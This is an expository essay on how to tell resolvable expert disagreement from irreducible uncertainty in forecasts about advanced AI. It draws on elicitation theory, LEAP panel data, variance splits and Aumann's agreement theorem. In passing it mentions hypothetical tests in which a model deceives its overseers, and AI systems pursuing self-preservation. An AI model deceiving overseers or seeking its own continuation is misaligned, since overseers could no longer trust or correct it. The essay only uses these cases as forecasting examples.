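# Separating resolvable disagreement from irreducible uncertainty in expert forecasts about advanced AI

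## What does it mean for a disagreement to be resolvable?

Experts disagree widely about when artificial intelligence (AI) will outperform people at most intellectual work, and about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Governments and companies have to act on such forecasts long before anyone can check them. Risk analysts faced the same problem with volcanoes, nuclear reactors and the climate, and developed expert elicitation to deal with it. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* describes it as a process that gets experts to reason carefully about an uncertain quantity in their own field and to state the result, often as a probability distribution. Morgan adds that it is not a cheap replacement for doing the science.

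A disagreement between experts is resolvable to the extent that they could close it before somebody has to make a decision based on their forecasts, through steps such as agreeing on what the question means, sharing what they know, or waiting for evidence already on its way. These steps would remove only some of the spread in a panel's answers.

Expert estimates of the risk from AI span nearly the whole probability scale. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% estimate for an existential catastrophe caused by AI with the effectively zero estimate of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. For a less extreme example, suppose one forecaster puts the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century at 40% and another puts it at 4%.

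### What the two numbers mean

Both numbers are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. They aren't measured frequencies, because there are no past centuries with advanced AI in which to count catastrophes. They can be read as betting rates, so the forecaster at 40% thinks 40 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens. Some risk analysts would use probability only for chance and represent missing knowledge in other ways. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) takes the more common view that a probability can express lack of knowledge just as well. Morgan's paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* treats purely verbal descriptions of uncertainty as inadequate. The example shows why, since both forecasters could have answered "unlikely", which would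 have hidden the tenfold gap between them.

When the answer is a date or a quantity, the forecaster gives a distribution rather than a single number, usually through a few quantiles. The 5% quantile is the value that the forecaster thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below. For the year in which AI first outdoes the best human scientists at research, a forecaster might give 2028, 2033 and 2060 as the 5%, 50% (median) and 95% quantiles. The range from 2028 to 2060 shows *within-forecaster uncertainty*, the spread of outcomes that one person thinks possible. If a colleague's median is 2050, the 17 years between the medians are *between-forecaster disagreement*. A panel can have much of one and little of the other, and a variance formula can split its total spread between them.

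*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens, and about nine in ten true values fall between her 5% and 95% quantiles. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being well informed. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a person who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Calibration is measured over many forecasts, so one outcome reveals little about it. If the century passes without a catastrophe, the forecaster at 4% will have given that outcome 96% and the other forecaster 60%, which favors the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.6.

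### Where the gap could come from

*Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) draws on a literature review and a small set of interviews to identify ten causes of expert disagreement, with examples from health and nutrition. For forecasts about AI, most of these causes can be grouped into five sources: how forecasters interpret the question, their evidence, their priors and models of the world, errors of judgment, and motives.

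The two forecasters may have answered different questions. If one counts any AI accident that kills a million people and the other counts only human extinction, they might still agree on the probability of each. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts' estimates are hard to compare because they have no timeframe. Field tried to prevent this kind of problem by defining artificial general intelligence as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists, because earlier surveys had found that answers shift with the definition. This source of disagreement takes the least effort to remove of the five.

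Forecasters may also disagree because they have different evidence. For example, one may have seen unpublished tests in which a model deceived its overseers, while the other has not. An *informational disagreement* is one that arises this way and would end if the forecasters pooled what they know. Field's survey of 111 AI experts gives some reason to suspect this kind of disagreement about AI risk. In the survey, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common subgoals such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field thinks this gap in knowledge influences how people judge the risk, but the influence could equally run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the literature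 on it. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship.

Two forecasters who consider the same question and the same evidence can still have different *priors*, the probabilities they start from before taking that evidence into account. Suppose one starts from the record of past technologies, none of which ended civilization, and puts the probability of catastrophe at 4%. The other starts from what tends to happen to a species when a more capable one arrives, and puts it at 40%. Their odds, 1 to 24 and 2 to 3, differ by a factor of 16. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies each forecaster's odds by the ratio of how likely that evidence would be if catastrophe were coming to how likely it would be if not. If both accept that a finding is ten times likelier in a world headed for catastrophe,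 their probabilities rise to about 29% and 87%. The gap between them widens from 36 percentage points to more than 57, while their odds still differ by a factor of 16. It takes much more evidence, all pointing the same way, to bring both close to the same answer.

Public disagreement about AI seems to be mostly about how the world works. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, they found 7,526 pairs of arguments with incompatible conclusions and looked in each pair for root disagreements, which would remain even if the pair's other disputes were resolved. Of these root disagreements, 40.1% concerned cause and effect, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% present facts and 11.1% values. For instance, LeCun and Yampolskiy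 both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues expect research to narrow disputes about causes and the passage of time to narrow disputes about forecasts, while disputes over definitions and values call for translation or negotiation. This is encouraging, but the arguments people give on a podcast may not be the ones that persuaded them, and a causal question that research can answer in principle may still be unanswered when the decision has to be made.

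Forecasters may also disagree because of errors of judgment. The forecaster at 4% may have multiplied low probabilities for five steps, forgetting that the later steps become more likely once the first has happened. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* lists mental shortcuts and overconfidence among the problems an elicitation has to address. Testing forecasters on questions with checkable answers can expose some of these errors.

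Motives can also affect forecasts, since a researcher whose reputation rests on warning about AI, or an executive who sells it, has reasons to give a number he doesn't believe. Deroover and colleagues point out that interests can also make an expert unwilling to admit uncertainty, and that a worldview can have a similar effect without the expert noticing. But an outsider's impression that experts are biased is weak evidence that they are. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, asked 342 Americans about disputes over forecasts in seven domains, from climate to terrorism. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly tended to blame the experts' bias, whereas more educated and cognitively able people tended to blame the complexity and randomness of the world.

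### Chance and missing knowledge

Risk analysts also sort uncertainty by its origin. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge and *aleatory uncertainty* from chance. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) illustrates both with a coin. The outcome of a single toss is aleatory, and doubt about whether the coin is fair is epistemic. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) restates the standard view that more data can improve the estimate of the odds but does not change the variability itself. Chance alone does not make people disagree, though, because two people who know that a coin is fair will both give heads a 50% probability.

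Uncertainty labeled "aleatory" is not necessarily irreducible, because the label depends on the model as well as on the world. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way it might be reduced, through more data or a better model, and aleatory if that person foresees none. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, point out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so uncertainty that had counted as aleatory would become epistemic.

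In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a US panel on earthquake hazard compares two ways to model earthquakes near a site. An analyst can treat them as random events with a certain yearly rate, or can model individual faults whose positions and stresses are unknown. Both models give about the same average hazard and total uncertainty, but the fault model classes far more of that uncertainty as epistemic, meaning due to lack of knowledge. Forecasters of AI have the same choice. One analyst might assign a yearly rate to serious AI accidents, while another models the companies, their training methods and their safeguards. Both could forecast a 40% chance of an accident, but the second would attribute nearly all of the uncertainty to ignorance.

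Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still keep the distinction because, within a given model, it shows which uncertainties could be reduced. They also warn that shared ignorance makes events dependent on one another. If ten AI developers each have a 10% chance of losing control of a system, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is about 65%, and the probability that all ten do is one in ten billion. If all ten instead rely on the same safety method, and the 10% is doubt about whether that method works at all, both probabilities are 10%.

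### Irreducible by what date?

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that the available experiments can reduce, so what counts as epistemic depends on which experiments are available. For AI forecasts, that depends on time and money. *Irreducible uncertainty* is then uncertainty that no evidence obtainable before a stated date, on a stated research budget, would remove. Uncertainty about whether a safety method will still work on the models of 2030 may be irreducible for a decision due next month but reducible for one due in 2031.

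One can put a number on this. The framework that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adopt measures uncertainty by its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over the possible answers. What an experiment can be expected to remove is

expected gain = H(before) − average of H(after).

Suppose the forecaster at 40% knows that a large experiment will finish within the year, and expects it to move her to either 70% or 10%, with equal chances. (The two have to average 40%, or she should already have changed her forecast.) With logarithms to base 2, her entropy is 0.97 bits now and will average 0.68 bits afterwards. The experiment would remove about 30% of her uncertainty on average, and the other 70% is irreducible by that date unless other evidence arrives.

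Part of the remainder depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. *The AI Risk Spectrum* observes that estimates of AI risk depend heavily on assumptions about how institutions will respond, and research in 2027 cannot establish what a government will do in 2035. A *conditional forecast*, which predicts one thing assuming another happens, can at least isolate this part. Suppose both forecasters give a 50% chance of catastrophe without effective regulation and 2% with it. If one gives effective regulation a 21% chance and the other 96%, their overall forecasts of catastrophe will still be about 40% and 4%. They would then disagree only about politics, and more research on AI systems would do little to bring their forecasts closer.

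### Agreement is a separate matter

Whether experts agree and whether evidence could settle the question in time are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| | Evidence could settle it before the decision | No evidence will settle it before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts agree** | All give about 50% that a new model can break into a well-defended network. A month of testing would show. | All give about 50% that the government of 2035 will restrict the training of AI. |
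| **Experts disagree** | Some give 60% and others 10% that a safety method that works on small models will work on large ones. An experiment would take six months. | Two forecasters have agreed on a definition and shared their evidence, and still give 40% and 4% for a catastrophe this century. |

The top left cell is easy to overlook, because a panel in agreement looks like a panel with nothing left to find out.

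A survey can measure how much experts disagree and how uncertain each of them is, but not how far their opinions will move once new evidence comes in. Hoffmann, Fischbeck and McWilliams took both measurements in *Attributing foodborne illnesses to their food sources using large expert panels*, and found that having several measures helped to identify the appropriate kind of risk management. Disagreement among confident experts is a different problem from disagreement among unsure ones, and Dieckmann and colleagues think decision-makers would find the second especially troublesome. The National Academies panel was willing to use the spread among experts as a stand-in for how far opinion will move, but admitted that this assumes at least one of the current experts will turn out to be right.

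For a decision-maker, whether an estimate is likely to change often matters more than whether the uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic. The panel noted that a sensible bettor accepts the same odds on a coin before the toss as after it, while the coin is still covered, although the uncertainty has changed from aleatory to epistemic. But if the estimated hazard at a finished plant rises above the legal limit, the owner faces a very expensive refit, and if it falls, the owner gains little. An estimate that is likely to move therefore calls for more caution than a stable one with the same average. A government that approves an AI system on an estimate of 4% faces a similar asymmetry if the estimate could jump within a year and the system would be hard to recall.

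Suppose a safeguard is worth its price whenever the probability of the catastrophe it prevents is above 10%. The forecaster at 40% would buy it and the forecaster at 4% would not. If a six-month experiment is likely to bring both forecasts to the same side of 10%, a short delay may be justified. If nothing will change their forecasts before the safeguard has to be in place, waiting only adds to the risk, and the buyer has to choose between them on other grounds, such as which forecaster has the better track record.

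## How much do forecasts about advanced AI differ, and where does the spread come from?

The fullest current measurement of how far experts differ comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters (generalists who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. All participants answer five or six questions a month and explain their reasoning in writing. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes later surveys that extend to catastrophic risk.

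The researchers wrote rules in advance for deciding the right answer to each question, and they pay prizes for accuracy. For quantities, they usually ask for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. The panel does not perfectly represent the field. Of the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for these differences barely changed the results.

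### What the panel expects

In 2025 the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. A quarter of the experts expected 9% or less, and a quarter expected 30% or more. They disagreed more about medicine. The median expert expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while a quarter expected 10% or less and a quarter expected 50% or more.

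Individual experts' uncertainty was about as large as the disagreement among them. On the work-hours question, the median expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, nearly the same as the interquartile range of the panel's forecasts. On the drug question, the median expert's percentiles were 10% and 43%.

Profession explains little of the spread. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, few of them statistically significant. Some panelists drew opposite conclusions from the same events. One wrote that progress since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another thought progress over the same period had been "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems to follow.

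*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) presents the LEAP panel's newest timelines, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming that most panelists do agree by then, the median expert's central date for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a central date of 2047.

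The dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so an expert who gave exactly these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%). The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty, not disagreement between experts.

### Splitting the spread in two

The *law of total variance* gives a way to put the two quantities on one scale. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of how far outcomes typically fall from the mean. Suppose someone picks a forecaster I at random and then draws an outcome Y from that forecaster's distribution. The variance of Y is

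V(Y) = E[V(Y | I)] + V(E[Y | I]).

The first term, the within-forecaster part, is the average of the forecasters' own variances. The second, the between-forecaster part, is the variance of their means.

Suppose two experts forecast when AGI will arrive. One forecast has a mean of 2030 and a standard deviation of 4 years, and the other has a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 12 years. The within-forecaster variance is (4² + 12²)/2 = 80. The overall mean is 2040, 10 years from each expert's mean, so the between-forecaster variance is (10² + 10²)/2 = 100. The total variance is 180, and disagreement makes up 56% of it.

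Because the formula squares distances, extreme forecasts have a large effect on the result. If a third expert joins with a mean of 2100 and a standard deviation of 12 years, the within-forecaster part rises to about 101 and the between-forecaster part to about 867. Disagreement then makes up 90% of the total, even though the first two experts' forecasts haven't changed. This problem is smaller for many of LEAP's questions because their answers are percentages, which must fall between 0 and 100, but forecast dates can be centuries away.

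Across all questions where panelists could express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance to within-forecaster uncertainty and 51% to between-forecaster disagreement. The shares vary by question and date. The within-forecaster share fell from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030 in forecasts of AI-assisted work hours, but rose from 41% for 2027 to 48% for 2040 in forecasts of drug sales.

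Three quantiles are not enough to determine a variance, so the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers. They used a beta distribution for quantities with a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit, such as dollars invested. In each case they chose the curve whose quantiles came closest to the stated ones. They then used the survey weights to average the curves into one pooled distribution, and applied the law of total variance to it.

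Half of each panelist's probability lies below the 25% quantile or above the 75% quantile, where the shape of the curve is an assumption. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable there. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal distribution, has 1.9 times the variance of a normal distribution with the same quartiles. If every panelist's true variance exceeded the fitted one by that factor, the within-forecaster share would be about 65% instead of 49%. The raw quartiles for work hours and drugs, which require no curve, suggest that the two parts are of similar size, but a more exact split would depend on the choice of curve.

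### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about its effects?

A forecast of AI's economic effects depends on how fast the forecaster expects AI to advance and on what they expect a given advance to change. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two expectations. They surveyed 69 economists, as well as AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026.

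They described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, it can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, and forecast economic outcomes both overall and assuming each scenario came true. Their median forecast for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) over the five years to 2030 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario.

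Because each forecast was tied to a scenario, the researchers could apply the law of total variance a second time and split the variance into four parts instead of two. The table shows the results for the economists' forecasts of GDP growth and labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Source of the variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
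|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about outcomes at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about outcomes at a given pace | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the pace | 0.3% | 0.2% |

On these figures, economists disagree almost entirely about how AI of a given capability would affect the economy, and hardly at all about how capable AI will be. Economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion after comparing published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). He wrote, in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve, and much less over how quickly businesses will adopt it or how well it can substitute for human services.

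The arithmetic behind the 0.3% helps to reconcile the two. Disagreement about the pace contributes

(difference in expected growth between the scenarios)² × (variance of the forecasters' probabilities for the rapid scenario).

Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario 5% and another gives it 25%, so the variance of their probabilities is 0.1² = 0.01. This disagreement adds 0.01 to the variance of their growth forecasts if both expect rapid progress to raise annual growth by one percentage point, and 1 if both expect it to raise growth by ten points. The total variance of economists' actual GDP forecasts for 2030 was about 2.2, of which disagreement about effects accounted for about 0.36.

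The economists' disagreement about the pace of AI barely affects their growth forecasts because most of them think even rapid progress would add only about a percentage point to growth. Timing would matter far more to the forecasts of people who expect an economic explosion once AI is good enough. Cunningham's comparison includes industry forecasts well above those of the economists, and Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may lack the people with the most extreme expectations, so each conclusion may be right about the forecasters it describes.

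The four-part split also depends on several assumptions. Respondents gave a range of outcomes only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted distributions to both (normal ones for GDP growth) and used them to infer each person's distribution for the other two scenarios combined. For some respondents this was impossible because the implied variance was negative, which can happen when a person gives the rapid scenario a high probability and a wide range of outcomes but keeps the overall range narrow. The researchers dropped the economists' distributions that had this problem, between 11% and 21% of them depending on the question and the date. That probably removed a disproportionate number of people who take rapid progress seriously.

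Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also means that some disagreement about AI progress is counted as disagreement about its effects. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. A rough calculation suggests that this difference accounts for only one or two percent of the total variance, because median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were just 0.6 percentage points apart.

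Karger and colleagues also note that two people may have pictured different abilities under the same label. Based on the written explanations, they think most respondents who departed from the descriptions assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. None of these problems seems large enough to reverse the ranking for this group of economists, though the ratio of 16.1 to 0.3 shouldn't be taken literally.

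The two within-forecaster parts for GDP growth in 2030 add up to 84%, far above LEAP's average of 49%. This is probably because growth has a long record and fluctuates for many reasons unrelated to AI, so forecasters start from similar numbers and leave room for shocks. They have no such record to start from when they forecast sales of AI-discovered drugs.

### Disagreement created by wording

Some of the difference between forecasters may come from how questions are worded rather than from disagreement about the future. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, working with the research group AI Impacts, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The first group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the second group's gave a 50% chance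 by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. Respondents received one question or the other at random, so the 69-year gap can't be due to the two groups having different evidence.

Both forecasts are now out of date, but the size of the wording effect is still informative. If an analyst had pooled equal numbers of the two groups without noticing the difference in wording, and treated 2047 and 2116 as their means, wording alone would have added 34.5², or about 1,190, to the between-forecaster variance, compared with a total of 180 from all sources in the two-expert example. Wording also affects forecasts of catastrophe. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question.

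Forecasters also choose different milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That could happen years before AI meets LEAP's test for AGI, so a gap between the two dates need not be a disagreement. The LEAP test itself comes in two versions. In a footnote to its timelines post, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher bar than the 90th percentile in the other version.

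Careful rules reduce such problems but don't eliminate them. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in school classrooms because panelists had read it in opposite ways. Another question led to a public dispute. The researchers had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the paper at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

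The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that three questions had become mixed up: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to pick "rapid" as its most common answer, and what share of the panel will pick it. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She also thinks the panel would be 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid and 20% likely if it weren't. She should then put the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. A colleague with identical beliefs who misread the question would answer 23%, and the two would seem to disagree. People with different beliefs could also seem to agree, since someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely could give the same number as someone who thinks the panel will answer at random.

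The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the paper and made the same correction to *Introducing LEAP*. The Institute's researchers defended the design, arguing that a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored unless someone decides whether it happened, and that a panel vote is one way to decide. They also said that the error had no large effect on the paper's main findings. titotal agreed that the rest of the paper stands, but thinks that nobody can now tell which question the panelists had in mind. Asking directly about the pace of progress, and then about the panel's verdict, would have avoided this problem.

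Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected in a comment on the post that even the slow scenario is ambitious. Respondents who expected slower progress than that had no option to choose. Both complaints are relevant to the work of Karger and colleagues, who used similar scenarios and also asked what a panel of experts would decide. Their figure for disagreement about the pace of AI therefore includes some disagreement about what the panel would decide.

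### What a variance split cannot show

The mathematics does not imply that discussion could remove the between-forecaster part of the spread, or that the within-forecaster part is irreducible. The two experts with means of 2030 and 2050 may already have shared all their evidence and still differ because they started from different priors. In that case, no amount of discussion would remove the 100 units of disagreement.

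The two forecasters could come to agree without knowing any more than before. Suppose each decides that the other is equally credible and adopts the average of their two distributions. The between-forecaster variance falls from 100 to 0, and the within-forecaster variance rises from 80 to 180. The total stays at 180, so the panel is as uncertain about the date as it was before they agreed.

A good deal of the within-forecaster spread may be uncertainty that evidence could remove. An economist's wide range for growth in 2030 reflects both recessions that nobody can foresee and doubt about whether companies that adopt AI become more productive. Data from 2027 and 2028 could reduce that doubt. Both sources of uncertainty widen the range, and three quantiles aren't enough to separate them.

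Forecasters who agree on a number may also disagree about the reasons for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarizes a LEAP survey from late 2025 in which forecasters who agreed on the direction of AI's effects gave sharply different reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and the boom in data centers to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenues without requiring more staff. If two such people give the same forecast for 2030, they add nothing to the between-forecaster part, but a year of disappointing revenues would make their forecasts diverge.

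Repeated surveys can at least measure how far opinions move. LEAP asked about AI's impact on society by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later, on a scale from 5 to 10 where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of participants ended up within one point of their earlier answer. We can't tell from the averages whether panelists were responding to nine months of news about AI, because they could also compare their forecasts with everyone else's and may have moved toward the group without learning anything about AI.

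## How can one tell whether a disagreement comes from different information?

If two forecasters differ only because each knows something the other doesn't, an honest conversation should end their disagreement. Aumann gave this idea a mathematical basis in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He proved that two people who start from the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule can't hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge between them. This means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The probabilities become common knowledge if the two people tell them to each other and trust each other's word.

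The proof is short. Let P be the narrowest event that is common knowledge between the two people. P divides into the different observations the first person might have made. Her probability q₁ for the forecast event is common knowledge, so she would give q₁ after any of those observations. The prior probability of the forecast event given P is an average of her probabilities after each observation, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning for the second person gives q₂. Since both use the same prior, q₁ = q₂.

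Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample can be described with a fair four-sided die, where two people estimate the chance that the roll is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns whether the roll is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is a 4. If the roll is a 1, Ann's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but Bob can't tell whether Ann knows his.

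They can still reach agreement by talking. Ann announces 1/2, and Bob learns nothing from this because she would say the same after a high roll. Bob announces 1/3, which rules out a 4, but Ann already knew the roll wasn't a 4. She then repeats 1/2. If the roll had been a 3, she would have changed her answer to 0 after Bob's announcement, so Bob can now rule out a 3, and he moves to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people who take turns stating their probabilities for an event, and update on each other's, will eventually agree if they share a prior and each has finitely many possible observations. They also showed that the two can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. So a panel whose forecasts have stopped changing may still have information to exchange.

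Agreement doesn't guarantee that people have combined what they know. Suppose two fair coins land, two people each see a different one, and both estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they have no disagreement to discuss, although together they know whether the coins match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare in their setting.

Later work made the theorem more practical. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that two people can very probably agree to within ε by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each knows. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) replaces perfect Bayesian reasoning with weaker calibration conditions. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) shows that even approximate common knowledge limits how much people can disagree.

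### Which premise fails?

Any of the premises can fail. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. People may also interpret the same words differently. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) shows that they can then agree to disagree even with a common prior.

A stated probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In an example of Aumann's, two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. One sees a single toss land heads, and the other sees three heads and one tail. Both then put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Further rounds of discussion can reveal the difference in evidence, but most surveys collect only the first estimate.

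The premise that matters most here is the common prior. Aumann attributes to economist John Harsanyi the view that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, defends a similar conclusion by asking where priors come from. He imagines that each person has a "pre-prior", a set of beliefs about how people come to have their priors, and requires that

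pre-prior probability of E, given everyone's actual priors = the person's own prior probability of E.

Suppose two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Under Hanson's condition, neither can think that their priors were equally likely to have been swapped regardless of the universe's size. Each has to believe that his own prior is correlated with the truth, and that the other's is correlated with it only insofar as it follows his. That is hard to believe if their priors differ because of genes for optimism, which siblings inherit by chance.

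A critic in the discussion *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality* objects that someone raised in the Dark Ages would have had worse beliefs, and that admitting this is no reason to abandon one's current beliefs. Hanson accepts that such a person fails his condition, but says he is addressing disagreement among people who all believe that none of them is crazy. His argument challenges anyone who defends an unusual prior, but it does not show that real forecasters share a prior or which prior they should adopt.

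### One gap with two causes

Suppose two forecasters share a 10% prior for an AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. The first has private evidence that is six times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, which raises her probability to 40%. The second has independent evidence that is only a third as likely if a catastrophe is coming, which lowers his to 3.6%. When they pool their evidence, the combined likelihood ratio is 6 × 1/3 = 2, so their odds become 2 to 9 and both assign a probability of 18.2%.

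Now suppose that 40% and 3.6% are the two forecasters' priors, and both see the same new evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2. They move to 57% and 6.9%, so the gap remains.

An initial survey would look the same whether or not the disagreement came from different information, but an exchange of evidence would distinguish the two cases. The Forecasting Research Institute tried such an exchange between people who were worried about AI risk and people who weren't. Convergence would suggest that different information caused the gap, especially if forecasters moved to the estimate the evidence supports (18.2%) rather than the midpoint of their first answers (21.8%). A lack of convergence is harder to interpret, since people may have evidence they can't share or may distrust what they hear.

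With many questions, an analyst can test for a shared prior without having the forecasters exchange information. *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (2019) studies how often information alone can lead two people to very different probabilities, and *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents* (2022) extends the analysis to larger groups. Calibrated forecasters who say at least 95% or at most 5% should be wrong at most one time in twenty. When one says 95% and another says 5%, one of them is wrong, so two calibrated forecasters can't clash like this on more than one question in ten. A single clash, such as the one between Yampolskiy and LeCun, can't show whether the forecasters share a prior.

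### Does disagreement shrink as the date nears?

Economists forecast the same number repeatedly as its date approaches, so researchers can use data to look for the cause of their disagreement. *Why do forecasters disagree?* (Patton and Timmermann, 2010) used a monthly survey of about 26 private forecasters. For each year from 1991 to 2008, it had forecasts of US GDP growth and inflation at 24 horizons, from two years to one month ahead.

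Disagreement among the GDP forecasts did shrink, from an average standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points at 24 months to 0.38 at 12 months and 0.07 at one month. But this alone doesn't identify the cause, because forecasters with different priors also converge as the year's data come in. The disagreement two years ahead is more informative, because news about the present economy becomes less useful for forecasting further ahead. Patton and Timmermann estimated the persistence of GDP growth at 0.89 a month, which means that about a quarter of a surprise remains after one year and 6% after two. Forecasters who differed only in their knowledge of the present should therefore nearly agree about the distant future.

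Optimistic forecasters also tended to stay optimistic. When predicting GDP growth more than a year ahead, a forecaster in the most optimistic third had a 66% probability of being in that third again the next year, twice what chance would produce. Participants could see one another's earlier forecasts, yet their views showed no sign of converging over the 18 years.

To separate the causes, Patton and Timmermann modeled each forecast as

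forecast = w × (forecaster's long-run belief) + (1 − w) × (forecast from current data).

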